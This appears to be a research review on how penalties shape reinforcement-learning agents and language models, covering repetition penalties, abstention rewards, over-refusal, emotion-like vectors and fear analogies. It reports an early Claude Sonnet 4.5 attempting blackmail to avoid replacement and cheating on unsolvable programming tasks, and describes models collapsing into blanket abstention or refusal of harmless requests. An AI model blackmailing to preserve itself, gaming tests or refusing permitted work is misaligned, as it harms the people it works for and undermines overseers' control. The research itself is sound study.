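Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent working through a task over many steps can get stuck, for example by repeating a failed command until it runs out of steps. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small penalty reduced this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as finding a knife, washing it and putting it away, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

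The penalty was one-fortieth of the reward for success, and it applied whenever the agent received an observation it had already seen in that episode. This indirectly penalized invalid commands after the first in an episode, because they tend to return the same stock message.

Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 steps with identical settings except for the penalty. The table shows how the agents behaved in ALFWorld rooms they had not seen in training.

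| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per episode | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid commands per episode, after the first | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks. Its advantage in exploration appeared before its advantage in success, which suggests that wider exploration caused the improvement.

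An agent that repeated itself for nearly all of a 50-step episode would lose about 1.2 times the reward for success. But the penalty applied to familiar observations, so the agent lost points for going in circles. A smaller penalty stopped agents from exploring in MysteryPath, where it applied to mistakes in new places and familiar squares were safe.

The comparison used a small model and only one trained agent per condition, and Dupty and colleagues note that larger models may get stuck less often. The effect on repetition also varied between tasks. In ALFWorld, repetitive steps fell from 45% for an agent trained by another method, GiGPO, to 12% for the penalised agent, but in WebShop they fell only from 43% to 41%.

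Combining penalties can also make repetition the easiest option for a model. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model to write social media posts, with a reward based on how closely each post resembled earlier posts that had drawn many likes, replies and reposts. Posts that failed checks for echoing, repetition or lack of diversity received a penalty score instead. They reported that stacked penalties drove the model to echo safe text. This was the developers' observation, not a controlled test, so it doesn't show which penalty was responsible or whether the number of penalties mattered more than their size.

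### When it pays to say "I don't know"

A language model can have a zero-cost region too, if its designer lets it decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − λ(1 − c)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct, c, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 it should always guess, at λ = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and at λ = 9 when it is more than 90% sure. A larger penalty makes abstaining optimal on more questions, so a model that often says "I don't know" may be maximizing its expected reward.

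Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models with λ = 1 on factual questions. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". They also tested R-Tuning, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. It finds questions that the model never gets right in 256 attempts, labels them "I don't know", and trains the model to copy the labels.

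The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without looking anything up. The share left unanswered is 100% minus the shares answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
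| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

Both reward schemes gave −1 for a wrong answer, but models trained with the two-valued reward almost never abstained, while those trained with the other abstained about half the time or more. The two-valued reward also gave −1 for abstaining, so a guess could only raise the reward.

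The extra abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. Compared with no extra training, TruthRL cut Qwen's wrong answers by 48.5 percentage points and its right answers by 4.1 points, avoiding about twelve errors for each right answer lost. Llama's right answers fell by only 1.1 points. R-Tuning made Llama abstain about as often as TruthRL did, but more often on questions it could have answered correctly, so Llama got far fewer right. R-Tuning uses no penalties, so penalties can't be the only cause of excessive abstention.

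During TruthRL training, the models came to abstain more on questions they kept getting wrong and less on questions they could sometimes answer. GRPO helps explain this pattern. If a group of replies to one question contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, the abstentions score below average and become less likely.

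### When a model stops trying to answer

Heavier penalties can make a model's caution less selective than this. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the same kind of reward on grade-school maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. For a model that treats every problem alike, answering has a positive expected reward only if the penalty λ is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3.

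At a λ of about 9, both training runs collapsed, and the models ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems. Abstaining on every problem was better than answering them all, which would have lost about 2 points per problem. Answering only the easier problems would probably have been better still, because a model with an overall accuracy of 70% is likely to be more than 90% sure of many of them.

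At a λ of about 3, the single run kept answering even though this penalty was also above the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. At first, each update favours abstaining, but a model that keeps answering also becomes more accurate. At λ = 3, its accuracy needs to rise only from 70% to about 75% before answering yields more expected reward than abstaining. If the model stops answering before then, as in the hot stove effect, it has no further attempts to learn from.

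The maths task had no control, but a logic task did. In the logic task, the model could make an unchecked claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt a proof that a program checked. In the control runs, attempts earned rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs where the guaranteed reward was initially the better choice, five of the runs with a real check kept making honest attempts and two ended undecided. All nine control runs stopped making honest attempts. The prospect of earning more by improving therefore kept some runs attempting proofs when they would otherwise have stopped.

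Introducing the guaranteed reward later in training also helped. On the harder logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 200 steps without the guaranteed reward and then added it. In three runs, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant problems throughout. Models trained with the guaranteed reward from the start fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The models that started without it trained for longer in total, but the result resembles those from the penalty curricula that kept robots walking.

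The penalty and the collapse would both occur without negative rewards. Adding 9 to every reward in the λ = 9 scheme gives 10 for a right answer, 9 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the shift does not change training. The model abstains because the reward for abstaining is nearly as high as for a right answer, with no risk of being wrong.

### Excessive refusal

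Safety training aims to make models refuse harmful requests, but it can also make them refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The abstention formula shows how such refusals could be optimal under a badly chosen reward. Suppose helping with a harmless request earns +1, refusing earns 0 and helping with a harmful one earns −99. The model should then help only if it is more than 99% sure that the request is harmless. If two of 100 similar requests are harmful and it can't tell which, its best policy is to refuse all 100.

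A designer who considers that too strict can lower the penalty or add one for refusing harmless requests. Better information also helps, even if the penalty stays the same, because a model that can tell the two harmful requests from the other 98 has no reason to refuse the harmless ones. The island agents in Mani and colleagues' study benefited in the same way from knowing how far they were from the water.

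Refusal can also spread because of how a network generalises. Bottman and Oblomkov found a close parallel in a model that judges whether programs are correct or buggy. Before reinforcement learning, it called 80% of correct programs correct. They then trained it only on buggy programs, rewarding it for showing that a program fails. Within 30 steps it called every correct program buggy, because the training included no correct programs. This was a single run on code rather than safety, but it suggests that training only on requests that deserve a refusal could teach a model to refuse in general, even with a modest reward or penalty.

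The R-Tuning results are another reason not to treat excessive refusal as proof that a model was penalized. Developers also teach models to refuse by training them on examples of refusals, and in R-Tuning this alone made models withhold answers they could have given.

### Negative rewards in a prompt

A model can also encounter a negative reward as text. In experiments by Austin and colleagues, models explored more when the rewards in their prompt were negative. The researchers didn't change the models' weights, so this was not training by penalty, and any effect lasted only as long as the numbers stayed in the prompt.

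The effect also depended on the names of the options. Labels such as "Highest" or "Phenomenal" drew the models to an option regardless of its reward, and the models often stuck with it as long as the rewards were positive. The labels had much less influence when the rewards were negative, apparently because a negative number served as evidence that the attractive label was wrong.

During training, the reward normally isn't part of the model's input. It only determines the size and direction of the change to the model's weights. If a GRPO group contains one option for each of the rewards 75, 50 and 25, subtracting the average gives +25, 0 and −25. Rewards of −25, −50 and −75 give the same three values, so the training would be identical. When the rewards were in a prompt, the same shift made the models explore more. Austin and colleagues measured choices, so their results don't show whether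 emotion-like representations inside the models played any part.

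## Whether these behaviours amount to a functional analogue of fear

A person who refuses a bet after a heavy loss may be afraid or may have judged it a bad bet, and the refusal looks the same either way. The behaviour of penalised agents is ambiguous in the same way, but some researchers still describe it in emotional terms. Huang and colleagues, for example, wrote that their robot hand learned "to be afraid of contact".

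A functional analogue of fear is a state that plays the same causal role as fear, whether or not the agent feels anything. Fear does more than make an animal avoid things, so avoidance alone doesn't qualify. In some penalised agents, avoidance sustains itself as it does in people. There is much less evidence that penalties also change what an agent pays attention to, as fear does.

### What threat does to attention and action

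Fear-induced narrowing is the reduction in attention, range of actions or willingness to explore that threat produces in animals and people. The idea about attention goes back to *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959), which proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues an individual uses, and that peripheral cues, which are only occasionally or partly relevant, drop out first. For example, a robbery victim might remember the knife clearly but not the robber's shoes. The idea is still influential but contested, and a 2024 review by Davis, Hogan and Hart discusses how accounts of trauma memory oversimplify it.

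The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson makes a similar claim about action. Her theory, as *Going beyond psychopathology* summarises it, is that negative emotions narrow the thoughts and actions that come to mind, and that fear narrows them to escape. This helps in an emergency, when a quick decision matters more than a creative one. *Always look on the bright side of life*, a study of adolescents, adds that this narrowing may do harm if it becomes chronic.

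Narrow attention and a narrow range of action may be separate effects. In *Low Arousing Positive Affect Broadens Visual Attention and Alters the Thought-Action Repertoire*, Jäger and Rüsseler (2016) broadened visual attention in some of their 72 participants, narrowed it in others, and left it unchanged in the rest. The groups did not differ significantly in the number or kind of things they felt like doing.

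Fear also leads to avoidance, which can sustain itself. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* describes the classic two-step explanation. A warning signal becomes frightening because harm tends to follow it, and any action that removes the signal then becomes a habit because it brings relief. Someone who always takes that action never finds out whether the harm would still have come. Laboratory studies support this. People's fear of a signal normally fades when the signal appears repeatedly without the harm, but it fades less if they can perform an avoidance response during those appearances. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reviews that evidence and reports that earlier avoidance did not affect how male rats' fear faded, so past avoidance may matter less than avoidance while the fear should be fading.

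Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that after people's fear had faded, they kept up an avoidance response that took little effort. Persistent avoidance is therefore weak evidence of fear even in people.

### Five marks of fear

These findings suggest five marks to look for in an agent:

- **Anticipation:** it acts on a prediction of harm before the harm arrives.
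- **Spread:** it also avoids harmless situations that resemble the dangerous one or lead towards it.
- **Smaller range:** it uses fewer actions or visits fewer places.
- **Persistence:** it keeps avoiding after the danger has gone.
- **Narrowed attention:** it makes less use of information that has no bearing on the threat.

The table applies them to the four behaviours. "No experiment" marks the cells for which there appears to be none.

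| Mark | Ending episodes early | Doing nothing | Avoiding exploration | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spread | No experiment | Probably, in a maths model | Probably, in the island agent | Only in theory |
| Smaller range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence | No experiment | No experiment | In theory and simulation | No experiment |
| Narrowed attention | No experiment | No experiment | No experiment | No experiment |

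Two of the marks, anticipating harm and narrowing the range of behaviour, are too easy to meet. Any agent that estimates future reward anticipates harm, as does a route planner that adds up road tolls. Nearly all successful learning narrows behaviour, since an agent that has found the best route stops taking the others. The other three marks better distinguish fear from ordinary learning.

The best evidence that pessimism spreads to harmless situations is the low value that the pacing agent in Island Navigation gave to inland squares, although some of that pessimism was accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov's maths model probably stopped answering easy questions along with the hard ones. In theory, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events whether they are good or bad.

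Persistent avoidance follows from the hot stove effect, in which a learner with an unlucky start never returns to a good option. In models of that effect, the option was good all along, whereas a direct test would remove a real penalty and continue training. The Q-learner that needed 23 good tries to recover from a single penalty of −100 suggests that avoidance would fade slowly. If it takes the penalised action on only 2.5% of its visits to that state, those tries will take about 920 visits. An agent that never acts at random would avoid the action forever, as long as the value of some alternative stayed at zero.

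Narrowed attention is the mark closest to Easterbrook's original idea, and it has the least support. A test would give an agent some information about danger and some about reward, then check whether adding a penalty made it use the information about reward less. The island agent instead made too little use of information about the threat, since it didn't distinguish dangerous squares from safe ones. Training on only the worst 5% of episodes does ignore information about success, but the designer built in that rule, and it applies whether or not the agent is in danger.

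### Models of anxiety that use the same equations

Some psychiatry researchers model anxious people with the same equations that engineers use to train agents. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review several of these models. One, by Zorowitz and colleagues, changes a single assumption in Q-learning. An ordinary Q-learner values a state by the best action available there. The pessimistic version mixes the best and worst actions:

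V(state) = (1 − β) × max Q(state, action) + β × min Q(state, action)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. At β = 0 the agent expects to choose well in future, and at β = 1 it expects to choose as badly as possible.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor that ends in a pit with a reward of −10. In each square, the agent can leave through a safe exit with a reward of 0 or take a step towards the pit. Rewards are not discounted.

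| Distance from the pit | Value at β = 0 | Value at β = 0.5 | Value at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | −5 | −9 |
| 2 steps | 0 | −2.5 | −8.1 |
| 3 steps | 0 | −1.25 | −7.3 |

The pit doesn't change the value of any of these squares for the ordinary agent, because that agent can always leave. But it lowers the value the pessimistic agent assigns to squares back along the corridor. If the square next to the pit also held a prize of 4, the ordinary agent would collect it and leave. At β = 0.5, the pessimistic agent would value the trip at 4 − 5 = −1 and stay away.

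Zorowitz and colleagues interpret a high β as the belief that future attempts to avoid danger will fail. That one belief produces an exaggerated sense of threat, fear of harmless situations and persistent avoidance, all of which are common in anxiety disorders. It also fits the clinical observation that anxious people tend to feel they have little control.

The SARSA agent's value estimates on the cliff path also accounted for its own mistakes, correctly, because it moved at random one time in ten. The pessimistic agent's estimates assume mistakes it wouldn't make. It can stay away even with complete information about the corridor, so more information about the pit wouldn't help. This makes it a poor model of the island agent, which behaved similarly but whose low estimates came from inexperience and from a network that didn't reliably distinguish between squares.

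In a study by Niv and colleagues that Mahajan and Seymour describe, people learned the values of options with the same average payoff but different spreads. The model that best fitted their choices had separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, as in Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm. People who learned more strongly from bad surprises avoided risk more. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in learning from reward, tracked the model's prediction errors. This supports a shared mechanism for risk aversion, but it doesn't show that the cautious participants were afraid.

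### A separate system for fear

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, added a second learner to an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent learns the value of each action from rewards and punishments combined. The second learner learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, and it pushes the agent to withdraw, which they call a Pavlovian bias. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this bias.

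For example, suppose the ordinary part assigns 0.5 to approaching and 0 to withdrawing, while the fear part adds 0.4 to withdrawing. The combined scores are 0.5 × (1 − ω) for approaching and 0.4 × ω for withdrawing, so the agent favours withdrawing once ω exceeds about 0.56.

They tested this in a gridworld with a goal worth +1, painful squares worth −0.1 and a 10% chance of slipping. Raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the total pain over 1,000 episodes but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because it had trouble finding the goal and an episode ended only when it did.

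Adjusting ω to the agent's recent prediction errors worked better. The agent was most cautious when those errors were largest. It was nearly as safe as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of zero because the slips never became predictable.

A constant bias can make an agent perform worse. In a second maze, one side had a reward of +0.1, and the other had +1 behind painful squares that took away at least 0.5. The larger reward was slightly better after discounting, and an agent without the bias went to each side about equally often. Agents with a strong bias chose the smaller reward, and the value of the larger one spread to fewer of the squares leading to it. In a third maze with three routes, a bias weight above 0.7 could increase both the pain and the number of steps. The agent favoured painless squares while it searched, but the search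 took so long that it repeatedly slipped onto painful ones.

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for a flexible bias in 28 people. In virtual reality, participants saw four kinds of jellyfish and had to touch each one or pull their hand away, and some outcomes included a painful shock. For two of the kinds, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment, and the shock came half the time. In the second half, the right choice avoided the shock 80% of the time. Participants received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with the 120 expected by chance.

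The direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant bias. The support comes from a model comparison, in which a model with a flexible bias fitted the data better than one with a fixed bias. Control only increased during the experiment, so a bias that faded with practice could have produced similar results. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would make some outcomes less certain over time.

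There is also clinical evidence for this kind of bias. *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which 101 people had to act or hold back under the threat of unpredictable shocks. In its model, participants with mood and anxiety disorders relied more on a Pavlovian bias towards holding back. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people also have trouble letting go of the aim of avoiding punishment when managing several goals.

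Most artificial agents have no separate fear system. The closest match is the fear model that Lipton and colleagues added to a DQN agent to predict catastrophe separately from reward. Yet Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a single system with a stronger reaction to punishment might behave in much the same way. If so, observers can't tell from choices alone whether an agent, or a person, has a separate fear system.

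### Emotion-like representations in language models

Researchers can look for such a state directly in a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" or "calm". To get a pattern of activity, or vector, for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activations over that emotion's stories, then subtracted the average over all emotions.

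The "afraid" vector responded to meaning as well as to frightening words. When a user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, the vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although almost nothing else in the message changed. The vectors also influenced behaviour when researchers added them to the model's activations as it ran, a technique called steering. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's preference score by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale. After a drop of that size, the model would choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time only about 15% of the time.

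Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, so while Claude writes a story they can follow a character's emotions. The model can still keep track of an emotional situation by attending to earlier parts of a conversation.

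*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes a set of scenarios in which an early version of Sonnet 4.5 learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had similar effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly.

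In these tests, desperation made the model take more drastic action rather than freeze. Nervousness restrained it, since reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Negative states therefore don't always lead to caution, and only the nervousness result resembles the effect of fear in people.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested fear more directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, judged from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Zhou computed a fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes, excluding any that showed disasters or damaged buildings, and added it while the model assessed 65 buildings, 37 of which were unsafe.

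| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged | Other buildings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 |
| Fear added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 of 37 | 0 of 28 |

Steering the model along a fear direction made it more likely to call a building unsafe but worse at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones, with a standard measure of discrimination falling from 1.52 to 1.03. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect. Most of the change came from the first stage of the task, in which the model described the damage it saw.

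This is the clearest case of an emotion-like state from one setting changing caution in another. The effect could still come from negative emotion in general rather than fear specifically. Zhou intended to compare it with sadness, but at every tested strength of the sadness direction, the model failed the study's check that it still worked properly. Raising alarms more readily is also different from taking in less information.

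Two other studies measured choices in gambling tasks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing fear through the prompt often made language models extremely risk-averse, and in some settings Qwen3-8B almost never gambled. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that inducing anger made some Qwen models try fewer different decks of cards in their first ten rounds and settle on a strategy earlier, but did not reliably make their later decisions worse. Narrower exploration is therefore not unique to fear either, since it also followed from anger, which usually increases risk-taking in people.

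Critics question how much the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of Sofroniew and colleagues' method with simple word vectors, which reflect only which words tend to occur near each other. These reproduced most of the evidence that a program can detect emotion concepts in stories, even those that never name the emotion. For example, a story about a desperate man may never use the word "desperate" but still contain many words that often appear near it. This weakens the argument from detection, but the paper did not test the steering results.

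*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that steering isn't enough either. A model can represent fear because a fictional character is afraid, and changing that representation will change the text. To show that an emotion belongs to the model itself, its representation would have to track the model's own history and circumstances in a way that human emotion concepts don't fully explain. Anthropic's results partly meet this standard. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt at a programming task and fell once the tests passed. But human writing also connects repeated failure with desperation, so the model could have learned the pattern from text.

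### The case for the analogy

Learning rules from engineering also fit human choices, and changing one parameter in them can produce behaviour that looks anxious. In both agents and people, avoidance sustains itself by preventing the experiences that could correct it. A person who avoids dogs, for example, has no chance to meet a friendly one. This parallel doesn't depend on what the agent feels or on whether it has anything like a nervous system.

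Several remedies also resemble exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear in safe conditions. An exploration bonus brings an agent back to the places it avoids, and a penalty curriculum starts with mild versions of the threat. Therapists sometimes let patients keep a safety behaviour, which can make the patients more willing to continue. The bonus that helped Huang and colleagues' robot hand had a similar effect, because it cancelled most of the penalty for a light touch.

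The island agent stopped pacing once it received information that distinguished dangerous squares from safe ones. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that anxious patients might likewise benefit from learning to tell what they can control from what they can't, though they haven't tested this.

The resemblance to exposure therapy has limits. A patient in therapy usually learns that the expected harm doesn't come, whereas the agents that recovered in MysteryPath still received a penalty for every false step and learned that the reward for reaching the goal outweighed the penalties.

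### The case against it

Optimal behaviour does not settle whether an agent has a functional analogue of fear. Many cautious agents are behaving optimally, because when the penalty for each step is large enough, ending the episode early gives the highest return available. This explains their caution without fear, but it does not rule fear out, since fear is often the right response too, as when an animal runs from a predator. Appealing to fear is therefore unnecessary unless there is other evidence for it.

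The stuck agents in MysteryPath are harder to fit into the analogy, because Malegaonkar and colleagues found that the agents' choices stayed highly random. Fredrickson argues that fear focuses behaviour on escape, but these agents lost access to most of the task without focusing on anything in particular.

The most serious objection is that most agents have no separate state that could function as fear. An ordinary Q-learner combines reward and punishment in one number. Once it has learned its values, missing a reward of 5 and incurring a loss of 5 affect its greedy choice in the same way. Neither changes how it perceives its surroundings or how far ahead it looks. Lipton and colleagues' fear model keeps a separate record of danger, but that record affects the agent only by lowering the same value estimates.

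Fear in people may also carry over into unrelated decisions, though the evidence is mixed. Zhou cites a meta-analysis that links fear to less risk-taking, but also a recent large experiment in which emotions from an unrelated source had no significant effect on risk preferences. A Q-learner penalised in one maze carries only its altered estimates into the next.

Language models are the best candidates for a state of this kind, since Zhou's fear direction carried over from emotional scenes to damaged buildings. But the researchers induced fear in these models by steering or prompting, so the results don't show that penalties in training would produce it. Anthropic reports that the later stages of Sonnet 4.5's training made the vectors for "broody" and "gloomy" more active and those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Those stages taught the model a whole character, and the report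 doesn't separate the effect of penalties from the rest. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with heavy selective penalties and one without, then compare their "afraid" vectors and their use of incidental information on a task new to both.

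## Whether punishment-based training limits flexible problem solving

Penalties could make agents less capable whether or not they produce anything like fear. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Heavy penalties narrow what a learner tries.
2. The narrowing lasts into the finished agent, or removing it is expensive.
3. Flexible problem solving, meaning success on tasks that differ from the training tasks, needs what the learner lost.
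4. No cheap remedy keeps the penalties and removes the harm.

If all four are true, developers of capable agents have a reason to avoid punishment-based training even if they care only about performance. One could also infer that states resembling suffering would be unproductive in advanced artificial minds, so competition would tend to eliminate them.

The first premise is false in general, because a penalty on every step often makes a learner explore more. It is true of some selective penalties, such as the tiny one in MysteryPath. Comparisons of similar agents trained with and without penalties, or with penalties of different sizes, give a better idea of what happens in ordinary tasks.

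### Direct comparisons of reward and punishment

In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) trained a simulated robot arm with two joints to bring its hand within a centimetre of a target. One version received only a reward for success, while another also received a penalty when a joint came close to its mechanical limit, where a real arm could damage itself. They tuned each version separately, then trained the best four settings ten times each.

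The penalty slowed learning. The penalised arm's cumulative positioning error over training was 44% higher. Its joints also spent more time near their limits, and a measure of potential damage was about 50% higher, although the penalty was meant to prevent this. By the end of training, neither difference was statistically significant.

In a follow-up, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter tried four ways of increasing the penalty as a joint neared its limit. The arm without a penalty ended with an average error of 39 mm.

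| Shape of the penalty | Total error during training, compared with no penalty | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the limit itself | +22% | 36 mm |
| Linear | +16% | 33 mm |
| Abrupt exponential | +44% | 36 mm |
| Smooth exponential | +71% | 24 mm |

All four penalties slowed learning, but none left the finished arm significantly better or worse. The slowest learner even ended with the smallest error.

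These experiments provide little evidence about heavy penalties. In the first, the tuned settings were a reward of 10 and a penalty of at most 0.1. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that combining reward and penalty in one number hides information, since a reward of 100 with a penalty of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10. This loss of information can't explain the result at the tuned settings, because the total was at least 9.9 when the hand was on target and never above zero elsewhere.

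The learning rule may explain it better. It changes the arm's behaviour only after outcomes that are better than expected, and it makes at least one full-sized change each time, however small the surprise. At the tuned settings, an unexpected reward of 10 would at first produce five changes, and escaping an expected penalty of 0.05 would produce one. Moving a joint away from its limit could therefore have a fifth of the effect of reaching the target, although the penalty avoided was only 1/200 the size of the reward.

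In an earlier study, Tamosiunaite and colleagues found that a penalty at the joint limits sped up learning in a similar task. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues call this a "lucky" case because the earlier researchers tuned their settings less systematically and used only one starting position and target at a time.

Other researchers have reported benefits from harsher rewards. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, trained a simulated arm to slide an object to a target. The usual reward was −1 per step until the object reached the target and 0 afterwards. They added an extra penalty, which they call pressure, before the object reached the target. The success rate in testing was 39% without the extra penalty, 59% with an extra −1, 69% with −5, 52% with −10 and 46% with −15.

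The balance between reward and punishment never changed, despite the apparent turning point. An extra −5 turns rewards of −1 and 0 into −6 and 0, which is six times the original reward, so any real effect must come from how reward scale affects the network's training. The effect may also be noise, because each setting had only one training run. Success was 57% when the extra −1 applied on a random 30% of steps and 35% when it applied on 40%. Five other settings have identical test results to three decimal places, which suggests an error in the table.

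Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020), in *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning*, had agents subtract a constant p from their own reward whenever an Atari game ended. In Breakout, missing the ball normally gives a reward of zero, the same as most harmless moves, so the penalty marks the mistake. They tried values of p from 1 to 200 on eight games. A penalty of 1 gave the largest average improvement, and larger ones did not help. In a bigger test, agents outscored ordinary DQN in 26 of 30 games, but they also used a second change to the reward, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of punishment.

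Bonyadi and colleagues offer a proof that self-punishment can't change which policy is best, because every game ends and so every policy receives the penalty p once. The proof leaves out discounting. With their γ of 0.99, a penalty of 1 counts as 0.37 if the game ends after 100 steps and 0.007 if it ends after 500. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to survive longer, which in many games also gives it more time to score.

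The best-replicated comparison comes from *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023), which trained 15 agents per setting to defend a simulated computer network. The standard task gives penalties but no positive rewards. Each penalty is 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on what the attacker has reached or what the defender does. The researchers changed these penalties during training, then scored every agent on the original ones over 100 steps, so scores closer to zero are better.

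| Rewards during training | Attacker that knows the network | Attacker that has to explore it |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties ten times smaller | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties ten times larger | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Only the two larger penalties ten times larger | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| Original penalties, and +0.1 when nothing is wrong | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| Original penalties, and +1 when nothing is wrong | −15.8 | −17.2 |

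Agents did about equally badly against the exploring attacker whether all penalties were reduced or the larger ones were increased, so severity alone doesn't predict these results. The altered reward itself may explain the poor results with larger penalties. It raises the penalty for restoring a machine to a clean state from 1 point to 10, but leaves the smallest penalty for a compromised machine at 0.1. An agent that learned to leave minor infections alone could have been correctly maximizing its altered reward. Adding positive rewards made little difference, so these defenders lost little by training on penalties alone.

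None of these four groups counted how many different actions or states their agents tried. Narrower exploration could have caused the slower learning or lower scores, but their results don't show that it did.

### A penalty that helps and then traps

In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) derive equations for a learner simple enough to analyse exactly. In each episode, it makes T choices between two options and receives a reward if all of them are right and a penalty otherwise. With T = 13, a learner that guesses gets every choice right once in 8,192 episodes on average. Without a penalty, it learns nothing from the other 8,191.

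Let ρ measure the learner's skill, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect choices, and let P be its chance of getting a single choice right. The sizes of the reward and the penalty, each multiplied by the learning rate, are η₁ and η₂. If the learner's weights keep a fixed overall size, the equations reduce to

rate of change of ρ = (η₁ + η₂)(1 − ρ²)Pᵀ⁻¹/√(2π) − ρ[η₁²Pᵀ + η₂²(1 − Pᵀ)]/(2T)

The first term is the useful signal, and the second is the noise that each update adds. A larger penalty increases the signal in proportion to its size, but it increases its part of the noise in proportion to its square. Early in training, nearly every episode brings the penalty. Solving the equation for T = 13 and η₁ = 1 gives these results for a learner that starts by guessing:

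| η₂ | Wrong choices once learning has settled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 48% |
| 1 | 50% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the learner improves slightly faster at first than it does without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.3, it stays close to guessing, but a learner whose error rate was already below about 39% would reduce it to 9%, which is a mathematical argument for introducing penalties late. With a penalty of 1, even a skilled learner would fall back to guessing.

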